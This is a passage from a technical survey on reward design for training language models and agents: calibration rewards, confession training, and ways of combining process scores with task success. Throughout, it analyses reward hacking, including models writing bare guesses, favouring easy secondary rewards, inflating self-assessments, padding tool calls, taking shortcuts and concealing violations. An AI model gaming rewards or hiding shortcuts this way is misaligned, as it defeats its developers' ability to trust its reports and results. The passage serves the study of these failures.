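A stated chance of success is easier to check than a progress estimate, because the attempt eventually succeeds or fails. The reward still needs the right formula. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is a common example:

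Brier penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take a model that is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question:

| Stated confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
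| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

The model does best by saying 70%. In general, if its true chance of being right is p and it states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Its stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p.

Squaring the gap between the model's confidence and the result is essential. Without squaring, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so training would teach it to overstate its confidence.

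### RLCR: confidence checked against the right answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses this formula:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not − (stated confidence − result)²

The reward includes correctness because the Brier penalty alone can favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.21. With correctness included, that answer earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average and the wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy under this combined reward is always to give the answer most likely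 to be correct and to state its true probability of being right.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The table includes calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, so lower is better.

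| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for correct answers had a Brier penalty of 0.37, which equals its error rate, as happens when a model always claims certainty.

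A model can have a low calibration error without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. In their survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues call this second ability metacognitive sensitivity and distinguish it from calibration. A model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier penalty of about 0.235. RLCR's penalty was 0.21, only a little better. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, RLCR's confidence was higher for the right one about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall.

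Writing an analysis of uncertainty improved calibration, but the calibration reward mattered more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they prompted the model rewarded only for correct answers to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. This suggests that instructing an agent to reflect on its chances of success would help much less than rewarding it for estimating them accurately.

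When the model answered each question several times, weighting the answers by its stated confidence picked the right one more often than a simple vote. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

### RLMF: confidence checked against the model's own consistency

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence a model expresses with how consistently it gives the same answer. If the model names the same capital city in nine out of ten samples, it should express about 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues call this faithful calibration. A model can be faithfully calibrated and still be wrong, for example if it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia with 100% confidence.

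Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), adds a judgement about this judgement. The model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence. Then it predicts what share of these scores match its consistency. The prediction earns:

self-judgement score = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of four scores match, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.55, its self-judgement score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If it predicts 0, the score is 0.44.

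The main reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, factual calibration and format. When a response is more faithful than its group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 plus the self-judgement score, a multiplier of 1.96 or 1.44 here. Less faithful responses get no multiplier, so a model can't make up for poor confidence scores by accurately predicting that they are poor.

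Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

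The paper's reported gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning is the relative improvement for Qwen3-8B, from 0.51 to 0.83. For Llama, the gain was about 9%. Qwen3-8B's gain comes largely from better transfer to other tasks. Ordinary training raised the model's faithfulness to 0.75 on its training dataset but left it at 0.20 on a hallucination detection test. With RLMF, the model scored at least 0.82 on every dataset.

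It is unclear how much of this comes from the self-judgements. The multiplier never falls below 1, so RLMF also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, and a fixed multiplier might have part of the same effect. Greater faithfulness also didn't always make confidence match correctness more closely. The Brier penalty, measured against the right answers, improved from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen3-8B but worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

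The same kind of self-judgement also helped choose training examples. Before training, the model rated how well its wording reflected its confidence on each question, and the method kept the highest- and lowest-rated questions. Training Qwen3-8B on these questions gave a faithfulness of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for randomly chosen questions and 0.72 for those on which the model was least faithful.

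In *Know What You Know*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, rather than having it state its confidence in writing. Right answers get more credit when confidence was high, and wrong answers get a smaller penalty when it was low. When every answer in a group is wrong, each still gets a penalty, so the model can learn from a group that GRPO would ignore. This avoids misreported confidence, but the probabilities also depend on wording, so they can be low when there are several ways to phrase a fact, even if the model reliably gets that fact right.

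### MAPR: predicting results before solving

Kim, Jang and Yang (2026), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, reward predictions that a model makes about mathematics problems from the question alone. In their method, MAPR, the model attempts each problem 16 times. In eight separate responses, it predicts how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be and which mathematical concepts will be useful. The prediction reward is the average of three scores:

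success-rate score = 0.01^(gap between predicted and actual success rate)

length score = 1 if the predicted length falls between the shortest and longest correct solutions, 0 if not

concept score = share of predicted concepts that appear in more right solutions than wrong ones

Suppose the model solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts, a rate of 0.75. If it predicts 0.65, the success-rate score is 0.01^0.1 = 0.63. If it predicts 0.25, the score is 0.01^0.5 = 0.10. With a suitable length (scored 1) and three good concepts out of four (scored 0.75), the average score with the first prediction is (0.63 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.79.

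The success-rate score is not a proper scoring rule for a single attempt. A model with a 70% chance of success would score about 0.70 on average if it predicted certain success, but only 0.19 if it predicted 70%. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the prediction with the success rate over 16 attempts, which is usually close to the true rate.

Combining these predictions with GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at every model size:

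| Model | GRPO | GRPO with MAPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 60.6% |

The paper's largest reported gain, 83.18%, is again relative. The smallest model improved from 11.8% to 21.6% on one set of competition problems.

Kim and colleagues argue that better self-prediction directly improves performance. During training, the model's predicted success rate fell to match its actual rate, and accuracy began to rise quickly at about the same time. Accuracy also tracked the prediction reward more closely than it tracked the number of training steps. This evidence is suggestive, but something else could have improved both skills. For example, learning to name useful concepts could help the model solve problems even if its estimates of difficulty had no effect.

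A faster version of MAPR also uses the model's predictions to save computation. Once the predictions are reliable, it skips problems that the model consistently predicts it will solve every time or never, since GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail. It also cuts off solutions that run well past the predicted length. This version reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO 1.28 times faster. The risk is that a model that wrongly predicts it can't solve a problem loses the chance to learn it, because the system never returns to skipped problems.

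### Applying these checks to agents

The methods differ in what they compare a self-assessment with, and only RePro's tests involved agents.

| Method | Self-assessment | Compared with | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | Progress so far | The agent's own reassessment | Agents in WebShop, ALFWorld and Sokoban |
| RLCR | Chance that the answer is right | The right answer | Single answers |
| RLMF | Whether its confidence scores are faithful | Consistency across the model's own samples | Single answers |
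| MAPR | Success rate, length and useful concepts | Statistics from 16 marked solutions | Single answers |

RLCR and MAPR check predictions against facts the model can't choose. RLMF's comparison is also measurable, but it concerns the model rather than the world. The agents that would gain most from checkable estimates have so far trained mainly on estimates of progress. RetroAgent is a partial exception because one version rewards the agent for correctly predicting whether it succeeded.

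An agent could instead estimate its chance of success at each step, and every estimate could be graded with the Brier score once the task ended. But the agent makes these forecasts before it has finished acting, so they can weaken its incentive to succeed. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent has forecast a 20% chance of it. After the Brier penalty, the agent receives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 if it succeeds and −0.04 if it fails. The difference is only 0.40, compared with 1 without the forecast. RLCR avoids this problem because the model states its confidence after answering.

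### Confessions about one's own conduct

An agent can also report on how it got its result. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After giving its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and OpenAI's policies.

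According to a summary of *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the reward for the confession is separate from the reward for the answer. For example, in the kitchen that already has an apple on the side table, a careless scorer gives the agent a reward of 1 for any apple there, so the agent walks to the table and stops. An honest report of this might then earn a separate reward of 0.5.

| What the agent reports | Total if a confession cancels the task reward | Total with separate rewards |
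|---|---|---|
| "I completed the task" | 1 | 1 |
| "I used an apple that was already there" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

If confessing to a shortcut lowers the agent's task reward, training discourages confession. Rewarding the confession separately removes the agent's reason to hide the shortcut. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that GPT-5 trained on the confession instead of the task in 25% of cases, and on ordinary tasks the rest of the time. Bensal and colleagues similarly reward only the reflection, but they reward it for leading to a better second attempt rather than for being accurate.

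The researchers tested whether the model would admit to violations in the response it had just given, and found that it could reveal misbehaviour that its main answer concealed. A full assessment also has to count false confessions, because a model that always confessed would never hide a violation, but its confessions wouldn't show which responses contained one.

Some confessions are easy to check. A simulator's record shows whether the agent picked up an apple, and a file's history shows whether a coding agent changed the tests it was supposed to pass. It is much harder to verify a confession that the model guessed or knew a claim was false. If the judge misses such a violation, training can reward the model for falsely denying it.

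Separate rewards also leave the incentive to take the shortcut in place. The agent in the kitchen earns the most by using the wrong apple and admitting it. Developers can learn about the flaw in the scorer from the confession, but training will keep rewarding the shortcut until they fix it.

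## How process scores and task success are combined

Most of the methods described so far train on both process scores and task success, so they need a formula for combining the two. Depending on the formula, process scores can serve only to break ties between successful attempts, or they can let a well-planned failure earn a higher reward than a success.

### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

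The simplest formula is addition. MaR, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds a knowledge score, a plan-following score and a correctness score, each between 0 and 1. Here are two invented answers to the same question:

| Answer | Knowledge | Plan-following | Correctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.85 |

The wrong answer scores 0.05 higher than the right one. If these two answers were the whole group, the wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and the right one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap. Such reversals may be uncommon in MaR, where rollouts with higher knowledge scores were more often correct, but the formula doesn't prevent them.

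A larger weight on correctness can ensure that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If a right answer is worth w, the worst right answer earns 0 + 0 + w = w and the best wrong answer earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so w must be greater than 2.

Even then, an agent can increase its average reward by succeeding less often. Suppose the weight on success, w, is 3, and writing very long plans raises the process scores by 0.6 on average but lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, perhaps because the agent runs out of steps. The agent gains 0.6 and loses 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, so its average reward rises by 0.15.

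Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem with a simple model. A language model can respond in a way that always earns an easy secondary reward, or in a way that pursues the main task and sometimes fails. With one set of values from their analysis, the average rewards are:

| Approach | Earns the main reward | Earns the secondary reward | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
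| Pursue the secondary reward | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Pursue the main task | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Training on the sum provably ends with the first approach, even if the model initially prefers the second. The proof covers any formula that treats the two rewards alike, but it describes the average update and leaves out the randomness of real training.

A larger weight on the main reward can reverse the result, but the weight needed depends on how hard the task is. If we ignore responses that earn both rewards, and a genuine attempt at the main task succeeds with probability ρ, pursuing the task has the higher average reward only if its weight exceeds 1/ρ. In the table ρ is 0.9, so a weight of 1.2 is enough. If ρ were 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 10. This fits experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, in which a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Lowering the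 weight on the secondary reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

Their secondary rewards included one for short answers to mathematics problems. When they added it to the reward for correctness, models learned to write only a guess. A good plan is much harder to write than a short answer, so plan scores may do less damage. But writing a good plan is still easier than finishing a long task, and the proof depends on this difference in difficulty.

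### Five formulas for the same group

The apple task shows how these formulas affect training. Suppose a grader gives each of the original four rollouts up to 1 point for its plan and up to 1 point for following that plan. The last five columns give each rollout's advantage under different formulas.

| Rollout | Process total | Success only | Sum | Sum, success worth 3 | Normalised separately | Process paid only on success |
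|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: searches, then delivers the hot apple | 0.85 | +1.73 | +0.91 | +1.61 | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| 2: plans well, uses the wrong table | 1.90 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.04 | +1.06 | −0.58 |
| 3: delivers the apple cold | 1.05 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.68 | −0.58 |
| 4: opens cabinets until time runs out | 0.60 | −0.58 | −1.37 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −0.58 |

With a plain sum, the failed rollout 2 gets more credit than the successful rollout 1. When success is worth 3 points, rollout 1 gets more credit and rollout 2 gets almost no update. Adding process scores only to successful rollouts gives exactly the same advantages as ignoring them, because this group has only one success. This rule changes the advantages only when at least two rollouts succeed.

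The "normalised separately" column applies GRPO's normalisation to success and to the process total one at a time, then adds the results. *GDPO* (2026) proposes this because a sum hides differences between combinations of rewards. For example, a success with no process points and a failure with one point both total 1, so GRPO can't tell them apart. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds two problems with a single standard deviation. The reward with the largest scale can dominate it, and rewards that pull in opposite directions can shrink it towards zero, which magnifies noise. (GDPO also rescales the result across the whole batch of tasks, a step the table omits.)

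Separate normalisation doesn't give success priority, though. In the table, rollout 2 still gets +1.06, almost as much as the successful rollout. Making success worth 3 points before normalising wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra weight. A designer has to apply the weight after normalising.

Experiments on separate normalisation have produced conflicting results. *GDPO* reports that normalising rewards separately eliminated a training collapse that occurred with GRPO in mathematics. Li, Woo and colleagues tested a similar method, MO-GRPO, and saw the same kind of collapse as when rewards were added together. These results are compatible if the first collapse came from mismatched reward scales and the second from a secondary reward that was easier to earn, because normalisation doesn't change how easy a reward is to earn.

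*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the rewards further by normalising process, format and correctness individually and applying the process advantage only to the reasoning text. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method beat outcome-only GRPO on all eight tasks, by 2.2 to 11.0 points on the four text-only tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and the method also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses, so the way the rewards are combined may not account for all of the improvement.

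### Groups where every rollout fails or succeeds

When all four rollouts fail, the process scores alone determine the update under any of the additive formulas. Suppose the grader gives four failed attempts at the apple task almost identical process totals:

| Failed rollout | Process total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | +1.41 |
| B | 1.40 | 0 |
| C | 1.40 | 0 |
| D | 1.39 | −1.41 |

A difference of a hundredth of a point produces an advantage almost as large as the +1.73 that the only success in a group of four receives. The same grader might rank A and D the other way round if it scored them again. In a group of eight, a single rollout that scores a hundredth below seven identical ones gets an advantage of −√7 ≈ −2.65. Giving success a larger weight doesn't prevent this, because all the rollouts being compared have a success score of 0.

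A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. The advantages of A and D would then be only +0.01 and −0.01. But this variant still favors whichever reward is easier to earn. In calculations by Li, Woo and colleagues, Dr. GRPO also ended up optimizing the secondary reward.

The arithmetic is the same when all four rollouts succeed, but the grader then chooses only among attempts that worked, so a bad choice does little harm as long as the agent keeps succeeding.

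### Paying process scores only on success

With a gate, a rollout receives its process score only if it succeeds. *ReCode* (2025) uses one for programming, rewarding the quality of the model's reasoning only when its program works. The paper introduces the gate because, if the two scores were simply added, a model could increase its reward by raising its reasoning score without writing better code. The gate also lets the model learn from groups in which every program works, whereas plain GRPO gets no training signal from these groups.

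*StructReward* (2026) uses this formula for questions about images:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Here "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution, and "consistency" measures whether the reasoning's last result agrees with the stated answer. If every score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer receives at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, so a right answer always receives a higher reward. A right answer with perfect reasoning receives 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.15, or about 1.21.

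Li, Woo and colleagues tested a gate with the reward for short answers. Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts when trained with the gate, and 22.0% when trained on the sum of the rewards. Training with the gate also made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, so it kept much of the benefit of the secondary reward. The researchers choose which reward controls the gate by briefly training the model on each reward separately and taking the one that changes the model least. This was correctness in every setting they tested.

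They prove that a gate on the main reward always leads training to pursue the main task in a simple model where both approaches are equally likely to earn the two rewards together. Without this assumption, a gate can favour the less successful approach. Under *StructReward*'s formula, a model that is right 40% of the time with perfect reasoning scores earns an average of 0.4 × 1.21 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.54, while a model that is always right but never matches the reference steps earns 0.35. This is an extreme case, but it shows that ranking individual answers correctly doesn't guarantee the highest success rate.

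The bigger drawback of a gate is that it removes the process signal from groups where every rollout fails. In the table of failed rollouts above, all four totals become 0, so the agent learns nothing. But learning from failed attempts was one of the main reasons to use process scores, especially for a weak agent on a long task.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a project in which a gate stopped a model from earning more reward by getting worse at its task. The guide attributes this partly to partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one, which opened the gate on a meaningful fraction of rollouts. For tasks with almost no partial success, it recommends supervised training beforehand, more partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

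*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise that centres the process scores of wrong answers, by subtracting an average, but leaves those of right answers unchanged. This limits how much fluent reasoning can raise the reward for a wrong answer, while preserving some difference between better and worse failures. However, in a group where every answer is wrong, subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the advantages, so small differences in the grader's scores could still have large effects.

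### Lowering the weight of process scores during training

Process scores may be most useful early in training, when successes are rare. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this with an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks of four types: choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cuts, and adding sound and transitions. Each step's score was the average of three scores from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

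They normalised the process scores separately, comparing each step with the same-numbered step in other rollouts, and added them to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. In one version the weight stayed at 0.5 throughout the 50 updates. In another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, so the agent finished its training on outcomes alone. The results are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Sound and transitions | All 81 test tasks |
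|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 | Not listed here |
| Process weight lowered to zero | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agent did worse on the other three task types than an agent trained only on outcomes. Its process scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. Lowering the weight improved results on all four types, but mostly on sound and transitions, where the agent trained only on outcomes took more than 60 steps per attempt. None of the process rewards helped with choosing shots or setting cuts.

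This evidence is unusually relevant because it involves a real agent and long tasks, but the largest gain needs some caution. The outcome score for sound and transitions comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the same family as the process grader, so some of the gain could reflect biases common to both models. On ordering shots, where a program checks the result, the largest improvement was 0.052.

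A process score that measures success directly may warrant a higher weight. In *ProcessThinker* (2026), a model makes several attempts to finish a problem from each step of its reasoning, and the step's reward is the share of attempts that succeed. On questions about videos, gains were largest when process rewards were weighted more heavily than the outcome reward. The process rewards still depend on correct answers rather than a grader's opinion, but they require many extra attempts.

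### Rewarding changes in progress

Another solution is to choose process rewards that can't change which behaviour is best. In the classic example of the problem, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 with a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If each metre towards the goal earns 0.1 points, a lap with 30 metres towards the goal and 30 metres away earns 3 points, and the bicycle can repeat it indefinitely.

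Subtracting 0.1 for each metre in the wrong direction makes every lap worth 3 − 3 = 0. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. A potential, written Φ, assigns a number to every state of the environment, such as closeness to the goal. The extra reward for a step is then:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The theorem says that adding this reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. Without a discount (γ = 1), the proof is short. The shaping rewards over an attempt add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because everything in between cancels. The potential of the end is set to 0, and all attempts at a task start from the same state, so every attempt receives the same total. Adding the same amount to every attempt can't change which is best.

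Other bonuses for progress lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts. Limiting the bonus to once per milestone prevents this repetition, but the bonus can still change which attempts score best.

RePro's progress reward looks like potential-based shaping. Ma and colleagues pay β = 0.1 times the rise from one estimate to the next. If p₁ to p_T are the agent's reassessments of its T steps, the total is:

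β(p₂ − p₁) + β(p₃ − p₂) + … + β(p_T − p_{T−1}) = β(p_T − p₁)

The theorem doesn't apply to this reward because the last estimate varies between attempts. If two attempts start at 0%, one that ends at 100% earns 0.1 more than one that ends at 0%. In the earlier example of buying a mouse, the progress rewards added up to 0.10, and setting the final potential to 0 would require deducting that 0.10 at the purchase.

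The larger problem is that the agent writes the estimates. *PGPO* (2026) explains that the classical result assumes fixed potentials that depend only on the state. RePro's agent reassesses after learning the result, so it could give the same shopping page 70% in a successful attempt and 30% in a failed one. Its estimates can also shift as training changes the model. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a strategy that gets more reward by producing flattering estimates.

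A progress measure outside the agent fits the theorem better. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model defines a progress function for each part of a task, and the method uses the combined function as a potential. For the apple task, such a function could count the goal conditions that are met. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any reinforcement learning system with feedback from a language model should use potentials or justify not using them.

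Plain GRPO, however, gains nothing from shaping that satisfies the theorem. If every rollout in a group receives the same extra total, subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the method gives credit to individual steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a grader's score for the reasoning as a potential, so the total bonus equals the score of the finished response. It claims that the best strategy stays the same, but this is doubtful because a bonus that differs between finished responses can change which response earns the most.

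Wang, Wang and colleagues base their process reward on how probable the model finds the reference answer after each step. They reward a step only when this probability exceeds its previous highest value, so a model can't gain reward by lowering the probability and then raising it again. But the total process reward depends on the highest probability reached, which varies between rollouts. The reward can therefore still affect which strategy is best, and they don't claim otherwise.

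### When stage scores improve on a final score

Potentials avoid changing the goal. RubricEM deliberately does change what training rewards, by giving each stage of research credit for its own score and for those of later stages. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues prove a condition under which this is better than giving every stage credit for the final report alone. The theorem uses these quantities, where k is the stage receiving credit and K is the last stage:

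| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Γ_k | The direction of parameter change that makes the text of stage k more likely |
| Y_j | The true quality of stage j |
| R_j | The grader's score for stage j |
| λ_kj | The weight of stage j's score in stage k's credit |

The ideal update for stage k would use the true qualities Y_j, giving Σ λ_kj E[Γ_k Y_j], where E is the average over rollouts and the sum runs over stage k and all later stages. RubricEM has only the grader's scores R_j, so it uses them in place of Y_j. Rewarding only the final report gives the update E[Γ_k R_K].

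The theorem assumes a limit ε_kj on how far the grader's errors can distort the update:

size of E[Γ_k (R_j − Y_j)] ≤ ε_kj

It also measures how much the final report leaves out. M_k is the distance between the ideal update and E[Γ_k Y_K], the update based only on the true quality of the report. Stage credit comes closer to the ideal whenever:

Σ λ_kj ε_kj < M_k − ε_kK

The left side is the most that grading errors can move RubricEM's update away from the ideal update. The right side is the minimum gap between that ideal and the update from the final score. Stage scores therefore help if the missing information they supply outweighs the error they add.

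RubricEM's weights for the Plan stage add up to 2.8. If the error limit ε is the same for every stage, the condition becomes 2.8ε < M − ε, or ε < 0.26M. The grader's distortion for each stage must therefore be less than about a quarter of the information missing from the final score. Nobody can check this directly, because the true qualities are unknown.

If the grader scores every plan 0.2 too high, the errors cancel out on average and don't affect the update. But if it overscores only the plans with confident wording, training makes confident wording more likely. The theorem is therefore most sensitive to biases that the agent can exploit by changing what it writes.

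The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent will write better reports. Its ideal update includes the quality of plans and searches, with weights that Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues chose. The condition could therefore hold even if better plans had no effect on the reports, and stage credit would then teach the agent to write better plans without improving its reports. The theorem applies to updates before normalisation, but RubricEM divides each stage's credit by its standard deviation, which can magnify small grading errors when the rollouts in a group have nearly equal scores.

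## Training on process judgements without task success

MaR and RubricEM add process scores to a score for the result. Other researchers score only the process, either because nobody knows the right answer or because they don't trust the measure of success.

### When nobody has the answer

In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) describe a problem they face at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. Most questions there come without a reference answer, and writing one by hand is expensive. The usual substitute is a grader that judges the final answer, but a grader that doesn't have the correct answer can easily accept a wrong one.

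In one of their examples, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent searches for Beijing's weather, makes up a temperature range for Shanghai and answers. A grader that judged the answer accepted it, but one that checked whether the agent had made all the necessary tool calls rejected the attempt, because the agent had never looked up Shanghai's weather or run the calculation.

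Reinforcement learning with tool-use rewards (RLTR) uses a judgement of the agent's tool calls as the reward. It splits the agent into a planner, which searches the web and runs code, and a summariser, which writes the answer. RLTR trains only the planner, and because the planner doesn't write the answer, it can't increase its reward by making a poor search sound convincing.

The grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outputs 1 if the tool calls are complete and 0 if something is missing. It judges each rollout several times, and the reward is:

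reward = average completeness verdict − penalties for repeated and invalid calls

If four of five verdicts are 1 and the agent receives a 0.1 penalty for repeating a search, the reward is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, regardless of what the summariser writes. A rollout in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

Li, Hu and Wang trained the planner on about 4,000 Chinese questions, first to imitate a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained whole agents, which plan and answer, on the same data. In the reinforcement learning baseline, the same grader judged whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentages for completeness on hard questions from their own data and for accuracy on 855 public questions with known answers.

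| Training | Completeness, 1.7B | Known answers, 1.7B | Completeness, 8B | Known answers, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Imitation, whole agent | 30.1 | 37.1 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Imitation, planner only | 35.3 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Reward for the answer, whole agent | 37.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| RLTR, planner only | 45.4 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 51.6 |

The completeness gains are hard to interpret because RLTR trains on completeness, and the model that scored the tests belongs to the same family as the grader. Questions with known answers are a better test, and on these RLTR beat training on the answer reward by 5.6 points with the smaller model and 6.4 with the larger.

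Some of that lead does not come from the reward. After imitation alone, the separate planner was already ahead by 2.3 and 3.0 points, so splitting the agent in two accounts for perhaps 40% to 50% of the final difference. The lead also depends on the training algorithm. The figures in the table come from PPO, but with GRPO the 8-billion-parameter RLTR planner reached 47.4% on the known answers, only 2.2 points above the baseline. Li, Hu and Wang give no error bars.

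The baseline is also weaker than the outcome rewards used in ALFWorld or mathematics, where a program checks the result. Here, both rewards come from the same model's judgements. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a grader without the correct answer gives a better training signal when it judges the tool calls than when it judges the agent's answer. It doesn't show that judging the process works better than rewarding a verified result. In a separate check against human labels, the completeness verdicts were also more accurate than the verdicts on the answer.

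The planner can also game a completeness judgement by making unnecessary tool calls. More calls look more complete, and a penalty for repetition may not catch slightly different searches that add nothing. The planner did make more calls as training went on, which could reflect this problem or be appropriate if it was searching too little before.

### The argument for supervising processes

RLTR would presumably train its planner on verified answers if it had them. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues for judging the process even when results are available. Ought was a research organisation working on AI tools for reasoning, and its example of a suitable task is a scientific literature review. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can't wait to see how every possible conclusion turns out. They trust a conclusion because the reviewer found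 the relevant trials, discarded the badly run ones and combined the rest.

Stuhlmüller and Byun point to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work before it was deployed because they understood its parts and the deployment plan. To train an AI system on judgements of its process, designers have to break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge each piece.

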